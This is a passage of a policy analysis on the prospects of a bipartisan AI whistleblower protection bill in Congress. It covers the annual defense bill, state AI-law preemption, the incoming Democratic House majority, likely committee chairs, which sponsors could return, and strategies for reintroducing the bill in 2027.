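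The public disagreements that Rosenberg and Rainey describe are over the size of the Pentagon's budget, money for munitions, and a Democratic proposal that could block funding for offensive operations against Iran. They do not mention AI whistleblowers. This is only weak evidence that the protections are missing, since reporters writing a short article on a huge package would have little reason to discuss a few pages of employment law.

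Once the text is public, senators will have little chance to change it. Thune could allow votes on amendments, but as majority leader he can also use his right to speak first to offer enough amendments of his own to block everyone else's. An approaching shutdown would give him good reason to block them. House leaders usually allow no amendments to a final defense bill.

The package still has to pass both chambers, and Thune cannot reach 60 votes in the Senate without Democrats. If the House passes something different, the Senate has to vote again.

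President Trump then has to sign the result. Lee reported in July that Trump had promised not to sign other legislation until the SAVE America Act reached him, but Trump has since signed at least one other bill, on permitting. A limit on the Iran war could give him another reason to object. A bill that reached him after about December 22 could also die unsigned when this Congress ends.

The House leaders' plan might slightly help the whistleblower amendment, because it would give negotiators another week. But supporters of other unfinished bills would have that week too. For example, Republicans were already looking for agreement on a last-minute stock-trading bill.

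Separately from the annual defense bill, the Trump administration wants a large military spending package that Republicans could pass through budget reconciliation, without 60 Senate votes. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reports Thune's doubts about whether the package has enough support. Even if it were revived, it would be a poor way to pass the whistleblower protections, because a ban on retaliation has little effect on the federal budget.

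### Could the defense bill override state AI laws?

Quinlan reported that Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the 2025 defense bill, but there are no known news reports of it being in the current one.

Adding it would be risky because Thune needs Democratic votes to pass a package that also keeps the government open, and many Democrats have already rejected preemption in other bills. They also have more reason to wait than they did a year ago, because they will run the House in less than a month. But leaders can trade many things in a package this large, and members may have only a day or two to read it.

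If the defense bill contained both preemption and the whistleblower protections, the groups that support the whistleblower bill would face the trade they ruled out in their December 2025 letter. They could not ask Congress to drop preemption and keep the protections unless leaders allowed amendments. Their objections would also carry less weight than they did against a separate AI bill, because the rest of the package, including a military pay raise, would be at stake.

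### Who will control the next Congress?

Democrats won the House in November. Rosenberg and Rainey describe Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the party's House leader, as the presumptive speaker from January 3, though the new House must still elect him.

The party division in the Senate affects who runs its committees. Hashim and colleagues, in their December survey of AI bills, expect Democrats to take control of Congress, which would include the Senate.

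The new Democratic majority in the House should help the bill. Six of its eight House sponsors are Democrats, and those who return will be in the majority. Lieu has served in the party's leadership as vice chair of its caucus, so he is better placed than Obernolte to ask for a markup or a floor vote. If both return, Lieu could become the lead sponsor and keep Obernolte as his main Republican partner.

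A Democratic Senate might not be enough to pass the bill, which would still need 60 votes if any senator tried to block it. With 51 seats, for example, Democrats would need nine Republican votes, and only three Republican senators have sponsored the bill. Trump will also remain president until January 2029, and the White House has never taken a public position on the bill.

Democratic control could even make Republican votes harder to win. A Republican who might support Grassley's whistleblower bill in a Republican Senate may more closely scrutinize a labor bill that Democratic chairs bring forward, especially if they add fines or protection for people who report violations of state AI laws.

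### Which sponsors could return?

Among the Senate sponsors, only Coons held a seat that was up for election in November 2026. Grassley and Schatz have terms until January 2029, and Blackburn, Hawley, Klobuchar and Slotkin have terms until January 2031.

Two of the other sponsors may leave the Senate anyway to become governors. Blackburn has announced a campaign in Tennessee, and Klobuchar has announced one in Minnesota. Losing Blackburn would hurt the bill more, because Grassley and Hawley would be its only Republican sponsors left in the Senate, and she has the best record of any senator of persuading Republicans to limit preemption. Democrats could replace Klobuchar as a sponsor much more easily.

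All eight House sponsors' terms end on January 3, and only those who won re-election can sponsor the bill again. Obernolte matters most because he is one of only two Republicans among them and has worked on AI law with both Lieu and Trahan. If he and the other Republican, Moolenaar, both stopped supporting the bill, it would no longer be bipartisan in the House.

### Who would run the committees?

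The table shows who would be next in line under Democratic control, based on seniority and current posts. None of these appointments is confirmed.

| Committee | Chair in this Congress | Next in line under Democrats | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Education and Workforce | Walberg | Bobby Scott of Virginia | Senior Democrat, and chairman from 2019 to 2023 |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Cassidy | Sanders | Leads the minority, and chaired the committee from 2023 to 2025 |
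| Senate Judiciary | Grassley | Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island | Next in seniority after Durbin, who is retiring |

The two labor committees matter most. Scott and Sanders both want stronger protections for workers, and they introduced the Raise the Wage Act together in 2025. Neither has an obvious reason to let a ban on retaliation sit in committee for nineteen months. With Democratic majorities, they could also get the bill through a markup without Hawley or any other Republican.

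Sanders, however, has warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of American jobs, and he may see a whistleblower bill as a small part of what workers need. If he put it in a broad labor bill on wages, layoffs or working hours, the combined bill would pass his committee easily and then probably fail on the Senate floor. Grassley and Coons would do better to ask him to move the whistleblower bill separately.

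If Republicans kept the Senate, the labor committee might still get a new chair. Cassidy's current term ends on January 3, so he could stay only if he won reelection. Another Republican chair might be more or less interested in the bill, but its sponsors could at least make their case to someone new.

Grassley will probably lose the top Republican post on the Judiciary Committee in January, whichever party wins the Senate. Republican rules limit a senator to six years as a committee's chair and six as its senior minority member. Grassley chaired Judiciary from 2015 to 2019 and again from 2025, and he was its senior minority member for a total of six years before and between those periods. He will have reached both limits in January, so he can stay only if his colleagues waive the rule.

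Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, a former chairman, was the most senior Republican on the committee after Grassley until he died. Thune offered a resolution honoring Graham on July 13, 2026, according to the Congressional Record. The committee's next Republican leader may care much less about whistleblowers than Grassley does.

This would hurt the bill only indirectly, because the Judiciary Committee never controlled it. Grassley would lose some staff, the power to call hearings and a good deal of bargaining power with other chairs. But he would keep his seat, and under a Democratic majority he would help most by finding Republican votes, which doesn't require a chairmanship.

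Among Democrats, a sponsor of the bill has a small chance of leading the Judiciary Committee. Whitehouse is ahead of Klobuchar and Coons in seniority, but he is also the senior Democrat on the environment committee and might prefer to lead that one. If he did, and Klobuchar became governor, Coons would be next in line and could hold hearings on AI whistleblowers.

### Trying again

Any member can reintroduce the bill once the new Congress meets. Grassley kept reintroducing his antitrust whistleblower bill until it passed, so he will probably do the same with this one, though he has not promised to.

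The harder decision is what text to use. Reintroducing the same bill would make it easier to sign up the old cosponsors quickly, but January is also the best time to fix the wording that Gitau and colleagues criticized. That small change should lose few votes. Adding the fines and criminal penalties they also propose could lose many, and new Democratic chairs might be tempted to do so.

The sponsors can also start earlier on the next defense bill. Slotkin sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Vindman, if he returns, would sit on its House counterpart. Either could offer the protections when their committee first votes on its defense bill, probably in the late spring or early summer of 2027. A simple majority of the committee could add them. The language would then be in one of the negotiators' starting texts, and they would have to decide openly whether to remove it.

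They would still want the labor committees to agree. House committees are especially careful about this, because a provision on another committee's subject can give that committee a claim to review the bill. But Scott would be easier to ask than Walberg, and Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on House Armed Services, would be in line to chair that committee. If the sponsors asked all of them in March, they would have nine months to settle objections before the final negotiations. In 2026 the sponsors filed their amendment in late June, three weeks before the Senate's only vote on whether to take up the bill.
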